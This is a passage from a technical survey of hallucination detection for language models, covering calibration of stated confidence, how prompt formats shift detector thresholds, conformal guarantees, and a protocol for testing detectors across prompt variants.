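When an application sees only the text of the answer, asking the model to state its confidence takes the least computation. Cheng and colleagues found that step-by-step prompts harmed this detector more than the others they tested, but Yoon and colleagues report that trained reasoning improves it. They compared six reasoning models with their ordinary counterparts on six datasets. Most of the models were at the 32-billion-parameter scale. Each model had to solve the question, assess its confidence and choose one of ten levels, from "almost no chance" to "almost certain". In 33 of 36 comparisons, the reasoning model was better on all the calibration measures. The table gives results for three pairs, with the ordinary model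 first.

| Dataset and pair | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA, Qwen2.5 → R1-Distill-Qwen | 0.718 → 0.727 | 0.129 → 0.042 | 0.769 → 0.782 |
| TriviaQA, GLM-4 → GLM-Z1 | 0.814 → 0.824 | 0.084 → 0.029 | 0.675 → 0.777 |
| TriviaQA, EXAONE-3.5 → EXAONE-Deep | 0.715 → 0.687 | 0.130 → 0.104 | 0.749 → 0.763 |
| NonambigQA, Qwen2.5 → R1-Distill-Qwen | 0.517 → 0.491 | 0.297 → 0.195 | 0.720 → 0.749 |
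| NonambigQA, GLM-4 → GLM-Z1 | 0.640 → 0.570 | 0.246 → 0.209 | 0.643 → 0.721 |
| NonambigQA, EXAONE-3.5 → EXAONE-Deep | 0.511 → 0.452 | 0.302 → 0.288 | 0.721 → 0.743 |

On NonambigQA, a set of unambiguous questions from NQ-Open, the reasoning models were less accurate but their confidence was more informative, so higher accuracy can't explain the improvement.

This contradicts Cheng and colleagues less than it seems to. Yoon and colleagues compared models trained to reason with ordinary models prompted to reason step by step, whereas Cheng and colleagues compared prompted reasoning with direct answers. Yoon and colleagues also cut the reasoning off at eleven points and asked for an answer and a confidence each time. Calibration improved steadily in the reasoning models as the trace went on. In the ordinary models, calibration on NonambigQA was best before any reasoning and worse by the end,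 which fits Cheng and colleagues' result.

To find out what helps, they edited the traces of R1-Distill-Qwen-32B and asked for a new answer and confidence.

| Trace, TriviaQA | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | 0.042 | 0.782 |
| Without the passage on confidence | 0.063 | 0.763 |
| Without hedging phrases | 0.109 | 0.837 |
| Without alternatives and backtracking | 0.161 | 0.734 |
| No trace | 0.150 | 0.689 |

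Backtracking and considering alternatives matter most for calibration. Ordinary models told to think step by step tend to go straight to a conclusion, and such a chain contains nothing to lower the model's confidence in it. A prompt can recover at least some of the benefit without a change of model. Three worked examples of the exploratory style improved every ordinary model in the test, and raised GLM-4's AUROC on TriviaQA from 0.631 to 0.796.

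The hedging result shows again why calibration and ranking need separate measurements. Without phrases such as "I think", the model stated either 95% or 65% almost every time. It became overconfident, but the 65% answers were mostly wrong, so the ranking improved.

On harder questions, stated confidence still did little to distinguish right answers from wrong ones. On the non-mathematical part of SuperGPQA, a set of multiple-choice questions, AUROC rose only from 0.522 for Qwen2.5 to 0.537 for R1-Distill-Qwen. The Brier score, the mean squared difference between confidence and outcome (1 for right, 0 for wrong), improved from 0.416 to 0.305, so the reasoning model was less overconfident overall.

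### When more thinking makes a model overconfident

Several studies report that reasoning makes models overconfident. *Reasoning about Uncertainty* tested o3-mini, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking on questions in science, law, accounting and other fields. The models' stated confidence was often above 85% even when they were wrong. They became more overconfident with deeper reasoning, and the increase was significant on questions they answered wrongly.

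The result for wrong answers needs careful interpretation. If every answer in a group is wrong, the group's ECE is its average stated confidence. The group also changes with effort, because the model corrects some errors and leaves others. Suppose that at low effort a model gets 60 of 100 questions right, with an average confidence of 90% on those and 80% on the rest. At high effort, it gets 80 right, with 95% on those and 87% on the rest. Confidence in wrong answers has risen by 7 points, but the gap between average confidence and accuracy has shrunk from 26 points to 13. Whether this is an improvement depends on how the application uses the stated confidence. If it flags answers below a fixed threshold of 85%, it would catch a typical wrong answer at low effort but miss one at high effort.

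The study also had no non-reasoning models for comparison and measured calibration error, not AUROC. Its results are compatible with those of Yoon and colleagues, because a reasoning model can be overconfident and still be less so than its non-reasoning counterpart. The reasoning models Yoon and colleagues tested also rarely gave a confidence below 55%.

*Don't Think Twice! Over-Reasoning Impairs Confidence Calibration* (2025) gave Gemini 2.5 Flash statements from reports by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) and asked it to predict how confident the experts had said they were in each one. The model's overconfidence rose from 6% to 21.3% as its thinking budget grew from 0 to 384 tokens. This task tests knowledge of expert opinion, not whether the model can detect errors in its own answers.

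*Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet* (2025) provides more direct evidence about hallucination. With more reasoning, the open-weight model gpt-oss-20b attempted more questions and hallucinated more. In one trace, its wording was uncertain at first and gradually became confident as invented details accumulated. The wrong final answer also tended to appear earlier and more often in longer traces. Welch and colleagues linked repeated mentions of an answer to higher confidence in it, so repetition may have raised the model's confidence here too.

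Yoon and colleagues also found that making a model reason longer, by appending "Wait" to a finished trace, did not necessarily improve calibration. They suggest that the quality of the thinking matters more than the quantity. Once a model has considered the alternatives it knows for a factual question, further reasoning adds no new information but can add arguments for a wrong answer.

The self-review in *Reasoning about Uncertainty* improved calibration for o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1 but worsened it for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. These models all date from 2025 or earlier, and their mixed results are a reason to test self-review on a newer model instead of assuming it will help or hurt calibration.

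## What a detector must satisfy across prompts

A change of prompt can break a detector in several ways, and fixing one failure often leaves the others in place. For example, a probe refitted on step-by-step replies still needs a new threshold, and recalibrating a confidence field doesn't help it rank answers if nearly every reply gives 95%. The table therefore lists five separate requirements. A "format" here means the replies that one model, at one setting, gives to one prompt variant.

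| Requirement | Precise condition | Failure it prevents |
|---|---|---|
| Same object | The score refers to the same thing in every format: the answer, a claim or the whole reply | A closing brace or an extra sentence changes the score of the same wrong title |
| Ranking | Within each format, wrong answers outscore correct ones well over half the time, in a direction fixed in advance | A detector that worked on direct answers ranks at chance, or backwards, after reasoning |
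| Threshold | Within each format, recall stays above a stated minimum and the false-alarm rate below a stated maximum, using one threshold or one per format | The application stops flagging errors, or flags nearly everything |
| Calibration | Within each format, a share $p$ of the answers given a probability $p$ of being wrong are wrong | "20% risk" means 20% under one prompt and 40% under another |
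| Scope | The detector returns "not validated" instead of a score when a reply is unlike those it was tested on | A parser turns a missing answer into full confidence |

The first requirement matters even when a detector scores each claim separately. Suppose it wrongly flags 5% of correct claims, independently of one another, and the application flags a reply if any of its claims is flagged. A correct one-claim reply then has a 5% chance of a false alarm, while a correct ten-claim reply has about a 40% chance ($1-0.95^{10}$). A prompt that leads to more claims per reply therefore raises the false-alarm rate for replies, even if the detector performs just as well on each claim. *Mycelium* (2026), a meta-study of hallucination detection, recommends reporting the score-aggregation rule and calibration procedure with every detector result.

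To meet the ranking requirement, a detector must score wrong replies higher than correct ones, because a reversed detector is worse than none. *HalluScan* tested six detectors on models of 1.5 to 3 billion parameters, and three gave higher hallucination scores to correct replies than to wrong ones. One of the three, semantic entropy, had the best calibration of the six after its scores were reversed. But finding out that a score needs reversing requires labelled answers.

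Ranking can also suffer when a prompt edit doesn't ask for a new format. *Reconsidering LLM Uncertainty Estimation Methods in the Wild* (Bakman, Yaldiz et al., 2025) tested 19 detectors on Llama-3-8B and GPT-4o-mini. Typos and earlier chat turns did little harm to most of them. An instruction to answer confidently and avoid hesitation did more harm, especially to probability-based detectors on GPT-4o-mini. Detectors that compare samples were less affected. The researchers designed the instruction as an attack, but a product team might add a similar line just to change the tone.

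### Why the threshold can fail while the ranking survives

Suppose a detector's scores are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, centred on 0 for correct answers and 1.5 for wrong ones. The difference between a random wrong answer's score and a random correct one's has a mean of 1.5 and a standard deviation of $\sqrt2$, so

$$\text{AUROC}=\Phi\!\left(\frac{1.5}{\sqrt2}\right)=0.86,$$

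where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. A threshold of 1.28 gives a false-alarm rate of $1-\Phi(1.28)$, or 10%, and a recall of $1-\Phi(1.28-1.5)$, or 59%.

Now suppose a CoT prompt lowers every score by 1. The size of the drop is invented, but Cheng and colleagues did observe the hidden and attention scores of wrong answers moving in this direction, towards "not a hallucination". The AUROC remains 0.86 because the gap between the two groups hasn't changed. But the old threshold is now 2.28 above the average for correct answers and 0.78 above the average for wrong ones, so the false-alarm rate falls to 1% and recall to 22%.

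The same holds for any strictly increasing function $g$ applied to all the scores in a format, such as the halving in the example of ten answers. Applying $g$ preserves the order of every pair of scores, and therefore the AUROC, but a threshold of $t$ on the new scores is equivalent to a threshold of $g^{-1}(t)$ on the old ones.

The base rate affects how much harm this does. Suppose CoT also halves the number of wrong answers from 30 to 15 per 100.

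| Per 100 answers | Direct, threshold 1.28 | CoT, threshold 1.28 | CoT, threshold 0.28 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers | 30 | 15 | 15 |
| Wrong answers flagged | 17.6 | 3.3 | 8.8 |
| Wrong answers missed | 12.4 | 11.7 | 6.2 |
| Correct answers flagged | 7.0 | 1.0 | 8.5 |
| Share of flags that are justified | 72% | 77% | 51% |

With the old threshold, CoT prevents 15 errors but the detector catches 14 fewer, so users see almost as many undetected errors as before. A team that checked only the share of flags that were correct would see an improvement, from 72% to 77%. Lowering the threshold by 1 restores the original recall and false-alarm rate and halves the number of undetected errors, but about half of the flags are then false alarms because there are fewer errors to find.

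### How a pooled AUROC hides the failure

A team might test the detector on an equal mix of both formats and calculate a single AUROC. With 100 answers from each prompt, 45 answers are wrong and 155 are correct. Pairing each wrong answer with each correct one gives four kinds of pair, depending on which prompt each answer came from.

| Wrong answer from | Correct answer from | Share of pairs | Chance that the wrong answer scores higher |
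|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | Direct | 30% | 0.86 |
| Direct | CoT | 37% | 0.96 |
| CoT | Direct | 15% | 0.64 |
| CoT | CoT | 18% | 0.86 |

The weighted average is 0.86, the same as before the prompt changed. In pairs that cross formats, the shift in scores helps more often than it hurts here, because direct answers have higher scores and are also wrong more often. If both formats were wrong equally often, the pooled AUROC would be 0.83, still too high to reveal that recall had collapsed in one of them.

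Pooling formats can also inflate a detector's AUROC when its scores depend on the format. A detector that gives every direct answer a 1 and every CoT answer a 0 cannot distinguish hallucinations from correct answers within either format, yet its pooled AUROC here would be 0.61.

A threshold set on the mixed data similarly meets the target false-alarm rate overall but misses it by a wide margin in each format. To flag 10% of all correct answers, the threshold would have to be about 0.89. It would then flag 19% of correct direct answers and 3% of correct CoT answers, and catch 73% of the errors in one format but 35% in the other.

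### How far thresholds move on real answers

Bakman and colleagues measured this problem with the average recall error. For each target recall $r^*$ between 0 and 1, they chose a threshold on 500 calibration answers and measured the recall $r$ it achieved on 1,000 test answers. The average recall error is the mean of $|r^*-r|$ over all targets. In the example with normally distributed scores, lowering every score by one standard deviation would produce an error of 0.26.

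The next table gives some of their results for Llama-3-8B. The test answers always come from TriviaQA, while the calibration answers come from TriviaQA, Natural Questions or GSM8K.

| Detector | TriviaQA | Natural Questions | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.035 | 0.065 | 0.073 |
| Average log-probability | 0.030 | 0.093 | 0.103 |
| Trained probe (SAPLMA) | 0.046 | 0.029 | 0.142 |
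| Degree matrix (similarity of samples) | 0.041 | 0.033 | 0.169 |
| P(True) | 0.035 | 0.087 | 0.255 |
| Attention score | 0.027 | 0.027 | 0.261 |
| Stated confidence | 0.172 | 0.182 | 0.280 |
| EigenScore | 0.040 | 0.096 | 0.295 |

Most thresholds worked well when the calibration data came from the same dataset. When the thresholds were calibrated on GSM8K instead, several detectors missed their target recall by 25 to 30 percentage points on average, about as much as in the invented example. EigenScore and semantic entropy both compare samples but are near opposite ends of the table, so comparing samples did not protect a detector by itself.

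Four detectors, including semantic entropy, stayed below 0.10 throughout. Bakman and colleagues single out semantic entropy and two of the others as consistently accurate, and write that all the rest exceeded 0.10 at least once. But the fourth, a variant of eccentricity, a sample-similarity score, reached only 0.098.

TriviaQA and GSM8K differ in subject and difficulty as well as in the form of the reply, so these figures don't isolate the effect of format. They also cover only recall, so they don't show how many correct answers the transferred thresholds would flag. A low error doesn't make a detector useful, because random scores with the same distribution in both datasets would also have an error close to zero. The threshold requirement is therefore worth checking only once a detector meets the ranking requirement.

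### Thresholds for each format

A team that controls the prompts can store a separate threshold for each one and look it up when a reply arrives. This completely fixes failures like the one in the example, but if a prompt makes the detector worse at separating errors from correct replies, changing the threshold can't correct that. If the AUROC fell to 0.60 under the same normal model, a threshold with a 10% false-alarm rate would catch only 18% of the errors.

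Setting a new threshold properly requires labelled answers. Without labels, the team can move the threshold by the difference between the average scores in the two formats. In the example, the overall average is 0.45 for direct answers and −0.775 for CoT answers, so the threshold would drop by 1.225 instead of 1. The extra 0.225 comes from the lower base rate, because fewer high-scoring wrong answers raise the average. The adjusted threshold would flag 15% of correct answers and catch 67% of wrong ones, which misses the target but is far better than leaving the threshold alone. This could serve as a stopgap while the team labels a sample, provided that the prompt mainly shifts the scores and doesn't also change their spread or ranking.

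### Probabilities when the base rate changes

Some applications show users a probability of error instead of a flag. To produce one, a team uses labelled answers to fit a function that converts scores to probabilities. That function depends on the base rate of errors, so a change in that rate makes it inaccurate, even if the score distributions for right and wrong answers stay the same.

In the direct format, a score of 1.5 is 3.08 times as likely for a wrong answer as for a correct one. With 30% of the answers wrong, the odds of an error are $(0.30/0.70)\times3.08=1.32$, or a probability of 57%. If only the base rate changes, from $\pi$ to $\pi'$, the corrected odds are

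$$\text{new odds}=\text{old odds}\times\frac{\pi'/(1-\pi')}{\pi/(1-\pi)}.$$

For a fall from 30% to 15%, the factor is 0.41, and the same score means a probability of 35%.

Correcting only for the base rate is unsafe when the prompt also shifts the scores. After the CoT prompt lowers the scores by 1, the equivalent answer scores 0.5. The old function gives it a probability of 23%, but the true figure is 35%. Correcting for the base rate alone would lower the estimate to 11%, further from the truth, because the score shift and the base-rate change had partly cancelled out. Refitting the whole function on labelled answers from the new format is safer.

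Research on image classifiers reached a similar conclusion before these detectors existed. *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* (2019) found that temperature scaling, which adjusts a classifier's confidence with a single number, kept calibration error low when the images changed slightly, but the error rose significantly as the changes grew.

Even perfect calibration does not keep recall constant. Suppose an application flags every answer with a probability of error above 50%, and the team refits the function for CoT. The false-alarm rate then falls from 9% to 3% and recall from 57% to 34%, because errors are rarer and it takes stronger evidence to push the probability of one above 50%. This cut-off minimises the combined number of false alarms and missed errors, but it doesn't suit a team that has promised to catch a fixed share of errors. A team has to decide before it changes the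 prompt whether to keep the probability cut-off or the recall, since a new base rate generally makes it impossible to keep both.

### Scoring the answer span or rewriting the reply

Scoring only the answer span is the simplest way to meet the same-object requirement. It works best when the new format only adds text around the answer, as in Cook and Song's comparison of constrained text with JSON, and less well when the new text influences the answer, as in Welch and colleagues' CoT experiments.

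Rewriting goes further by turning every reply into the form the detector was developed on. A JSON record, a paragraph and a chain of reasoning could all become "Walter Matthau's first movie was *The Indian Fighter*". A checker with a source document can check that sentence directly. A detector based on token probabilities needs another pass to score it, because the model never generated that sentence.

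Bakman and colleagues compared three ways of applying short-answer detectors to long replies. In each, GPT-4o-mini first divided the reply into claims.

1. The naive version scores the claim as if it were the answer to the original question.
2. Question generation writes a question that the claim answers, then scores the claim as the answer to that question.
3. Question and answer generation also has the model answer the new question. If the fresh answer agrees with the claim, the detector scores the fresh answer. If not, the claim gets the highest possible uncertainty.

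They tested these on 50 biography questions and 50 questions about a wider range of subjects. The third version generally ranked claims best, and the naive version generally ranked them worst. Writing five questions per claim and averaging the scores nearly always helped. Performance was still noticeably lower than on short trivia questions, so rewriting does not make a long reply equivalent to a short one.

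The third version has a weakness after CoT, because it tests whether the model would give the same answer without the reasoning. In the earlier example, CoT turned 15 of 30 wrong answers into correct ones. If the fresh direct answers repeated the original errors, all 15 corrections would disagree with them and get the highest uncertainty. These corrections alone would cause the detector to flag 18% of the 85 correct answers. Letting the model reason before each fresh answer should reduce this problem, but it takes more computation and brings back the long format that the rewriting was supposed to remove.

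The rewriting model can also make mistakes, such as dropping a "probably", merging two claims or silently correcting a date. A team needs to check the rewritten claims against the original replies before trusting scores computed from those claims.

### What a conformal guarantee covers

Conformal prediction sets a threshold with a guarantee that holds for any score distribution. Suppose a team collects 99 correct answers and sets the threshold at the 90th lowest score. If the next correct answer comes from the same source, its score is equally likely to take any of the 100 places when ranked with the other 99, so it has at most a 10% chance of exceeding the threshold.

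The argument requires exchangeability, meaning that the calibration answers and the new one could swap places without changing the probabilities. A new prompt breaks this condition if it changes the distribution of the scores.

Li, Magesh and Veeravalli (2025), in *Principled Detection of Hallucinations in Large Language Models via Multiple Testing*, extend the idea to several detectors at once. For each detector, they compare the new score with the scores of $n$ calibration prompts that the model answers correctly, and compute a conformal p-value:

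$$q=\frac{1+\text{number of calibration scores at least as high}}{1+n}.$$

A small value means that few correct cases look as suspicious. With $K$ detectors, they sort the p-values from smallest to largest and declare a hallucination if, for any $j$,

$$q_{(j)}\le \frac{\alpha}{(1+\epsilon)\sum_{i=1}^{K}1/i}\cdot\frac{j}{K},$$

where $\alpha$ is the desired false-alarm rate. The sum in the denominator makes the rule stricter to allow for detectors that are related to one another, and $\epsilon$ allows for the limited size of the calibration set.

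With four detectors, $\alpha=0.1$ and $\epsilon$ ignored, the limits are 0.012, 0.024, 0.036 and 0.048. Suppose the p-values are 0.030, 0.034, 0.035 and 0.300. The smallest is above the first limit, but the third is below the third limit, so the method flags the case. Three fairly low p-values can therefore trigger a flag together even if none of them would alone.

If the calibration set is large enough, the false-alarm rate stays below $\alpha$ with high probability over the choice of that set. The experiments don't test this guarantee directly. The default 1,000 calibration prompts were too few for a strong theoretical guarantee, and the researchers chose the multiplier in the rule empirically to reach a false-alarm rate of 10%. The results therefore show how many errors the method catches at a tuned false-alarm rate.

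The definition of "correct" also matters. A prompt counts as correct if at least 18 of 20 sampled answers pass a ROUGE-L threshold of 0.3. Since ROUGE-L rejects many long correct answers, a prompt variant that asks for paragraphs would leave mainly unusually short answers in the calibration set. These are not exchangeable with the correct answers users will see. Li, Magesh and Veeravalli mention a dataset on which low ROUGE-L scores made it hard to collect enough calibration prompts.

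The normal example shows what can happen when an assumption fails. If a prompt raises every score by 1, a threshold meant to flag at most 10% of correct answers flags 39%. If a prompt lowers every score by 1, the threshold flags only 1% of correct answers. The limit still holds, but recall, which the guarantee doesn't cover, falls from 59% to 22%.

A team that cares more about missed errors can calibrate on wrong answers instead. *Conformal Prediction Adaptive to Unknown Subpopulation Shifts* (Wang, Bakman and colleagues, 2025) does this to set a minimum recall. This method depends on the same assumption. In the example, 90% recall on direct answers requires a threshold of 0.22. After the scores drop by 1, the detector catches only 61% of errors at that threshold.

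*Pitfalls of Conformal Predictions for Medical Image Classification* (2025) shows that a guarantee over all classes together can fail when only the base rates of the classes change. A threshold calculated only from correct answers avoids this problem as long as the scores of correct answers keep the same distribution. But when a prompt turns wrong answers into correct ones, those answers may well score differently from the ones that were already correct.

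### Calibrating on a mixture of formats

Wang, Bakman and colleagues propose a method for applications where the mix of known groups changes. A classifier estimates the probability that a new case belongs to each group, and the method weights the calibration scores accordingly. If the group is certain, the method reduces to an ordinary conformal threshold for that group. When the prompt behind a reply is known, software can therefore use the threshold for that format without a classifier. The classifier would be useful where users write their own prompts or the model doesn't always follow the requested format.

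One experiment with Llama-3-8B used TriviaQA and GSM8K questions mixed in 100 different proportions. Without group labels, it weighted each calibration case by how similar its input was to the new one. Recall followed the target on average with both the standard and the weighted method, but varied much less between mixtures with the weighted one. Input similarity might not work as well for prompt variants, because two prompts can contain the same question and differ only in the format instruction. Comparing the form of the replies would probably separate them better. Neither comparison can supply a threshold for a format missing from the calibration data.

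Li, Magesh and Veeravalli found that combining calibration data from TriviaQA and CoQA modestly improved detection in most cases. This is encouraging for teams with few labels, but the multiplier was again tuned, so the result doesn't show that an untuned threshold from mixed data would keep the false-alarm rate at 10% in each dataset.

### No family of detectors leads everywhere

Different detectors catch different errors, so combining them makes sense. *When the Wrong Key Wins* (Tong, Bai and colleagues, 2026) compares four families of detectors on Llama-3.1-8B. The paper's own detector removes influential keywords from the question and measures how the model's preference between two candidate answers changes. The table gives the best AUROC within each family. ScientistQA asks the model to choose between two scientists, and DROP asks questions about a passage that often require arithmetic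 or counting.

| Family | ScientistQA | TriviaQA | GSM8K | DROP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keyword removal | 0.797 | 0.949 | 0.747 | 0.919 |
| Hidden states | 0.657 | 0.873 | 0.806 | 0.869 |
| Uncertainty across samples | 0.580 | 0.747 | 0.790 | 0.765 |
| Checking against evidence | 0.987 | 0.823 | 0.558 | 0.604 |

The evidence checker led on ScientistQA because it had the scientists' full profiles, but it was close to chance on GSM8K. The keyword detector needs a classifier trained on labelled answers, so its advantage over the detectors that compare samples comes partly from that training. *Mycelium* cautions that more supervision often makes detectors more accurate on familiar data but less portable.

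Tong and colleagues connect the differences to the kinds of error in each dataset. They classify 47.6% of the errors on TriviaQA and 7.2% of those on GSM8K as wrong knowledge, meaning confident errors that comparing samples tends to miss. The classification rules differed between datasets, so the percentages are only roughly comparable. But if CoT mostly removes errors caused by unstable reasoning and leaves wrong knowledge in place, the best detector for the old prompt may not be the best for the new one.

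The conformal combination also avoided the worst failures of its components. On TriviaQA, a simple word-overlap score caught between 30% and 57% of hallucinations at a false-alarm rate of 10%, depending on the model, while the combination caught 82% to 91%. On CoQA, the word-overlap score was the best single detector for two of the four models, and the combination was up to 4.4 percentage points behind the best detector. Combining detectors therefore seems to help mainly by protecting against choosing a bad one, which is useful when a prompt can change which detector is bad.

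Gains over the best single detector are smaller. On GSM8K, Tong and colleagues raised the AUROC from 0.806 to 0.821 by combining families. Bakman and colleagues combined all 19 of their detectors, using 100 labelled answers. The table gives their prediction rejection ratios, where 1 is again a perfect ranking.

| Method | TriviaQA, Llama | TriviaQA, GPT-4o-mini | GSM8K, Llama | GSM8K, GPT-4o-mini |
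|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best single detector | 0.78 | 0.77 | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Average of raw scores | 0.66 | 0.76 | 0.44 | 0.55 |
| Average of normalised scores | 0.78 | 0.83 | 0.62 | 0.67 |
| Linear model on calibrated scores | 0.82 | 0.77 | 0.75 | 0.72 |

Averaging raw scores did worse than the best detector in all four cases, because detectors with large numerical ranges dominate the average. Normalising each score by its mean and standard deviation helped a lot, but a team has to recalculate both after a prompt change because they depend on the data used to compute them.

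Combining detectors can also make an old threshold more sensitive to prompt changes. Averaging the scores of four independent detectors like the one in the normal example reduces the standard deviation to 0.5, so at a false-alarm rate of 10% the average catches 96% of errors instead of 59%. If a prompt then lowers all four scores by 1 and the threshold stays the same, recall drops to 39%, because the shift is now twice the standard deviation instead of equal to it. Real detectors are correlated, which reduces both the gain and the loss, but a better ranking does not protect against a shift that the detectors share.

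### Recognising a reply outside the validated formats

The scope requirement covers prompts and replies that nobody has tested. *Auditing VLM Benchmarks from Existing Evaluation Runs* (2026) provides an example from a related field. It describes software that looks for faulty items in multiple-choice benchmarks for models that read images. When the researchers tried the software on yes-or-no questions, one part found no option letters and abstained on every item, which was a clear warning. Another part still gave a statistically significant result but ranked the items no better than chance (AUROC 0.49), a failure that could be detected only with labels. The paper therefore places yes-or-no questions outside the software's demonstrated scope.

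Automatic tests for a change in the data are not enough either. *Diagnosing Conformal Prediction Failures Under Distribution Shift* (2026) applied two such tests to tables of data from before and during the COVID-19 pandemic. The tests detected a shift in every task but could not distinguish the tasks where the conformal guarantee failed badly from those where it held up. Monitoring conformal p-values can also miss a change. These values are spread evenly between 0 and 1 when the data are exchangeable, but *Conformal Blindness* (2026) proves that they can stay evenly spread after a drastic change.

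No test that uses only unlabelled scores can show whether a detector still ranks answers correctly under a new prompt. The prompt could leave the overall distribution of scores unchanged while making each score unrelated to whether the answer is right. The share of flagged answers would then stay the same, but the AUROC would be 0.5.

A detector can still check whether it is being used under the conditions in which it was validated. Before returning a score, the software can confirm that the model, prompt template and reasoning setting match a tested combination. It can then check that the reply is complete and contains a readable answer span, and that the reply's length and the span's position are within the ranges in the test data. If any check fails, the detector should return "not validated" instead of a default score. The application can then send the answer to a person, check it against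 a source or ask the model again in a tested format.

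## How to test a detector across prompt variants

A detector needs a list of tested formats before it can return "not validated" for untested ones. Making that list requires an experiment that changes only the prompt and keeps the questions, model and detector the same. No study described so far carries out the whole experiment, but most of its steps have a precedent.

1. List the formats that the application uses or soon will.
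2. Put the same questions to the same model in every format, and repeat the current prompt as a control.
3. Compare the replies to separate rewordings from changes of format.
4. Freeze the detector, including its layer, threshold and score direction, before scoring any of the new replies.
5. Label the replies with a grader whose error rate people have checked in each format.
6. Report recall, false-alarm rate and AUROC for every format, and draw attention to the worst one.
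7. Keep one format out of all these decisions and test it last.

### Choosing the variants

*What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (2026), an audit of how accurately models answer, is a useful guide for choosing prompt variants. It defines five for each type of task and separates the format change from changes in wording. For multiple-choice reasoning questions, the baseline prompt asks for only the letter of the correct option. Other variants put the instruction before the question or add three examples, while the format variant asks the model to think step by step and give the letter on the last line. Replies to the format variant are limited to 256 new tokens. A detector test should set a higher limit or count unfinished replies separately, because a reply that stops before its last line contains no answer to score.

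For the Matthau question, a similar list might look like this.

| Variant | Request | What it tests |
|---|---|---|
| Current prompt | Title only | Reference |
| Current prompt, repeated | Title only, with a new random seed | Random variation |
| Rewording | "In which film did Walter Matthau make his debut?", title only | Wording |
| JSON | A record with the actor, film and year | Fixed text around the answer |
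| Step by step | Reasoning, then the title on the last line | Text that influences the answer |
| Paragraph | A short biography that names the first film | Other claims around the answer |
| Bulleted list | Four facts, including the first film | An unfamiliar format, held out until the end |

Running the original prompt a second time shows how much the results vary by chance. *Enhancing Regime Shift Detection Using Unstructured Data* (2026), a finance study, included this control alongside several edited versions of a prompt. Sampling the original prompt again at a temperature of 0.2 moved the F1 score by up to 0.03. Putting the documents before the question moved it no further, so that effect was indistinguishable from noise.

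At least one variant should change where in the reply errors tend to occur. The image-description experiments in *Robustness of Internal Signals for Hallucination Detection in Vision-Language Models* show how a milder variant can fail to reveal a serious weakness. A prompt asking for the most obvious objects first changed no detector's AUROC by more than 0.042 on five of the six models. For the sixth, LLaVA-1.5-7B, the figures are identical under both prompts to the last decimal, including the share of hallucinated objects, which looks more like reused results than robustness.

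This prompt changed little, probably because models already describe prominent objects first. The researchers then asked for the smallest or hardest-to-see objects first, and hallucinated objects moved towards the start of the captions. On LLaVA-1.5-13B, two detectors that use attention patterns, SVAR and PAS, went from among the strongest under the ordinary prompt to close to chance. The drop was smaller on three newer models. An equivalent test for a text application would move the answer from the end of the reply to the beginning.

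### Separating rewordings from format changes

A detector that works on reworded prompts still needs to be tested on new formats. In *HACK*, Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues (2025) ran the best check on rewordings, using three models of 7 to 9 billion parameters. They selected trivia questions that a model had answered correctly six times out of six, then asked them again under four groups of prompts: instructions to be truthful, personas for the model, descriptions of two students taking a hard test (with deliberate typos), and ordinary requests for help. The models then got about 4% to 14% of these questions wrong.

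Simhi and colleagues fitted a linear probe for each group of prompts, using the hidden state at the last token of the answer, and tested it on the other groups. For Llama-3.1-8B on TriviaQA, the results were within 5% of those from probes fitted and tested on the same group, and the pattern was similar for the other models. This is encouraging for a team that rewords a prompt and keeps its old probe, but the answers were short under all the prompts, so the probe used the same part of the reply every time.

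Which questions the model got wrong changed much more than the probes' performance did. For any two groups of prompts, the sets of wrongly answered questions had a Jaccard similarity between 0.29 and 0.47. If each set contained 100 questions, they would have 45 to 64 in common. Even rewording a prompt can therefore change many of the questions the model gets wrong, and a team that compares only total error rates would not notice.

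A simple rule is to treat a variant as a rewording if the answer span stays in the same place and the median reply length changes by less than, say, a fifth. Testing the detector on several rewordings of one prompt then shows how much its results vary within that format.

### Freezing the detector and checking the grader

A detector includes everything that affects its score, including the layer and token it reads, the number and temperature of its samples, the parser, any entailment or rewriting model, and its own prompts. *Beyond In-Domain Detection* (2026) tests a detector that continues the conversation with follow-up prompts and looks for the turn at which a score changes direction most sharply. The researchers trained it on CoQA and tested it on mathematics, and AUROC stayed within a narrow range when they varied only the random choice of follow-up prompts. This check is worthwhile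 for any detector that asks the model questions, but it varies the detector's prompts and not the application's.

Because every question appears in every format, the team also has to split its data by question. Suppose the team fits a probe on direct answers to 2,000 questions and tests it on JSON replies to the same questions. The probe could do well because it has learned which questions are hard for the model, even if it extracts nothing useful from the JSON. The test should therefore exclude any questions used to fit the probe or set the threshold.

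The grader needs a separate check in each format because it can make more mistakes on long replies. Even a low error rate matters, since correct answers usually outnumber wrong ones. Suppose 369 of 2,460 answers are wrong, and the detector flags 60% of the wrong answers and 10% of the correct ones. If the grader marks every wrong answer as wrong but also marks 3% of the correct ones as wrong, it mislabels about 63 correct answers. The detector flags only about 6 of these, so measured recall falls from 60% to 53%. If the grader makes this mistake only on long replies, the long format will seem to lower recall by 7 points.

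If a grader is about 95% accurate, people need to check roughly 200 replies to estimate its accuracy to within 3 points. The team should do this separately for replies marked correct and replies marked wrong, for a total of about 400 per format.

### Following each question across two prompts

Once the replies have labels, comparing two prompts puts every question into one of four groups. The numbers in this example are invented.

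| Group | Questions | Wrong under the direct prompt | Wrong step by step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right under both | 1,925 | No | No |
| Wrong under both | 300 | Yes | Yes |
| Fixed | 200 | Yes | No |
| Newly broken | 75 | No | Yes |

Suppose a new prompt lowers the error rate from 20% to 15%, and recall at the frozen threshold falls from 60% to 50%. Either the detector has become weaker or the remaining errors are harder to catch. Overall recall would fall in both cases, so telling them apart requires measuring recall within each group of errors.

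| Errors | Harder errors: direct → step by step | Weaker detector: direct → step by step |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong under both | 50% → 50% | 60% → 50% |
| Fixed | 75% → no errors left | 60% → no errors left |
| Newly broken | no errors yet → 48% | no errors yet → 48% |
| All errors | 60% → 50% | 60% → 50% |

The detector catches the same share of the 300 persistent errors as before if the remaining errors are just harder, but a smaller share if the detector itself has become weaker.

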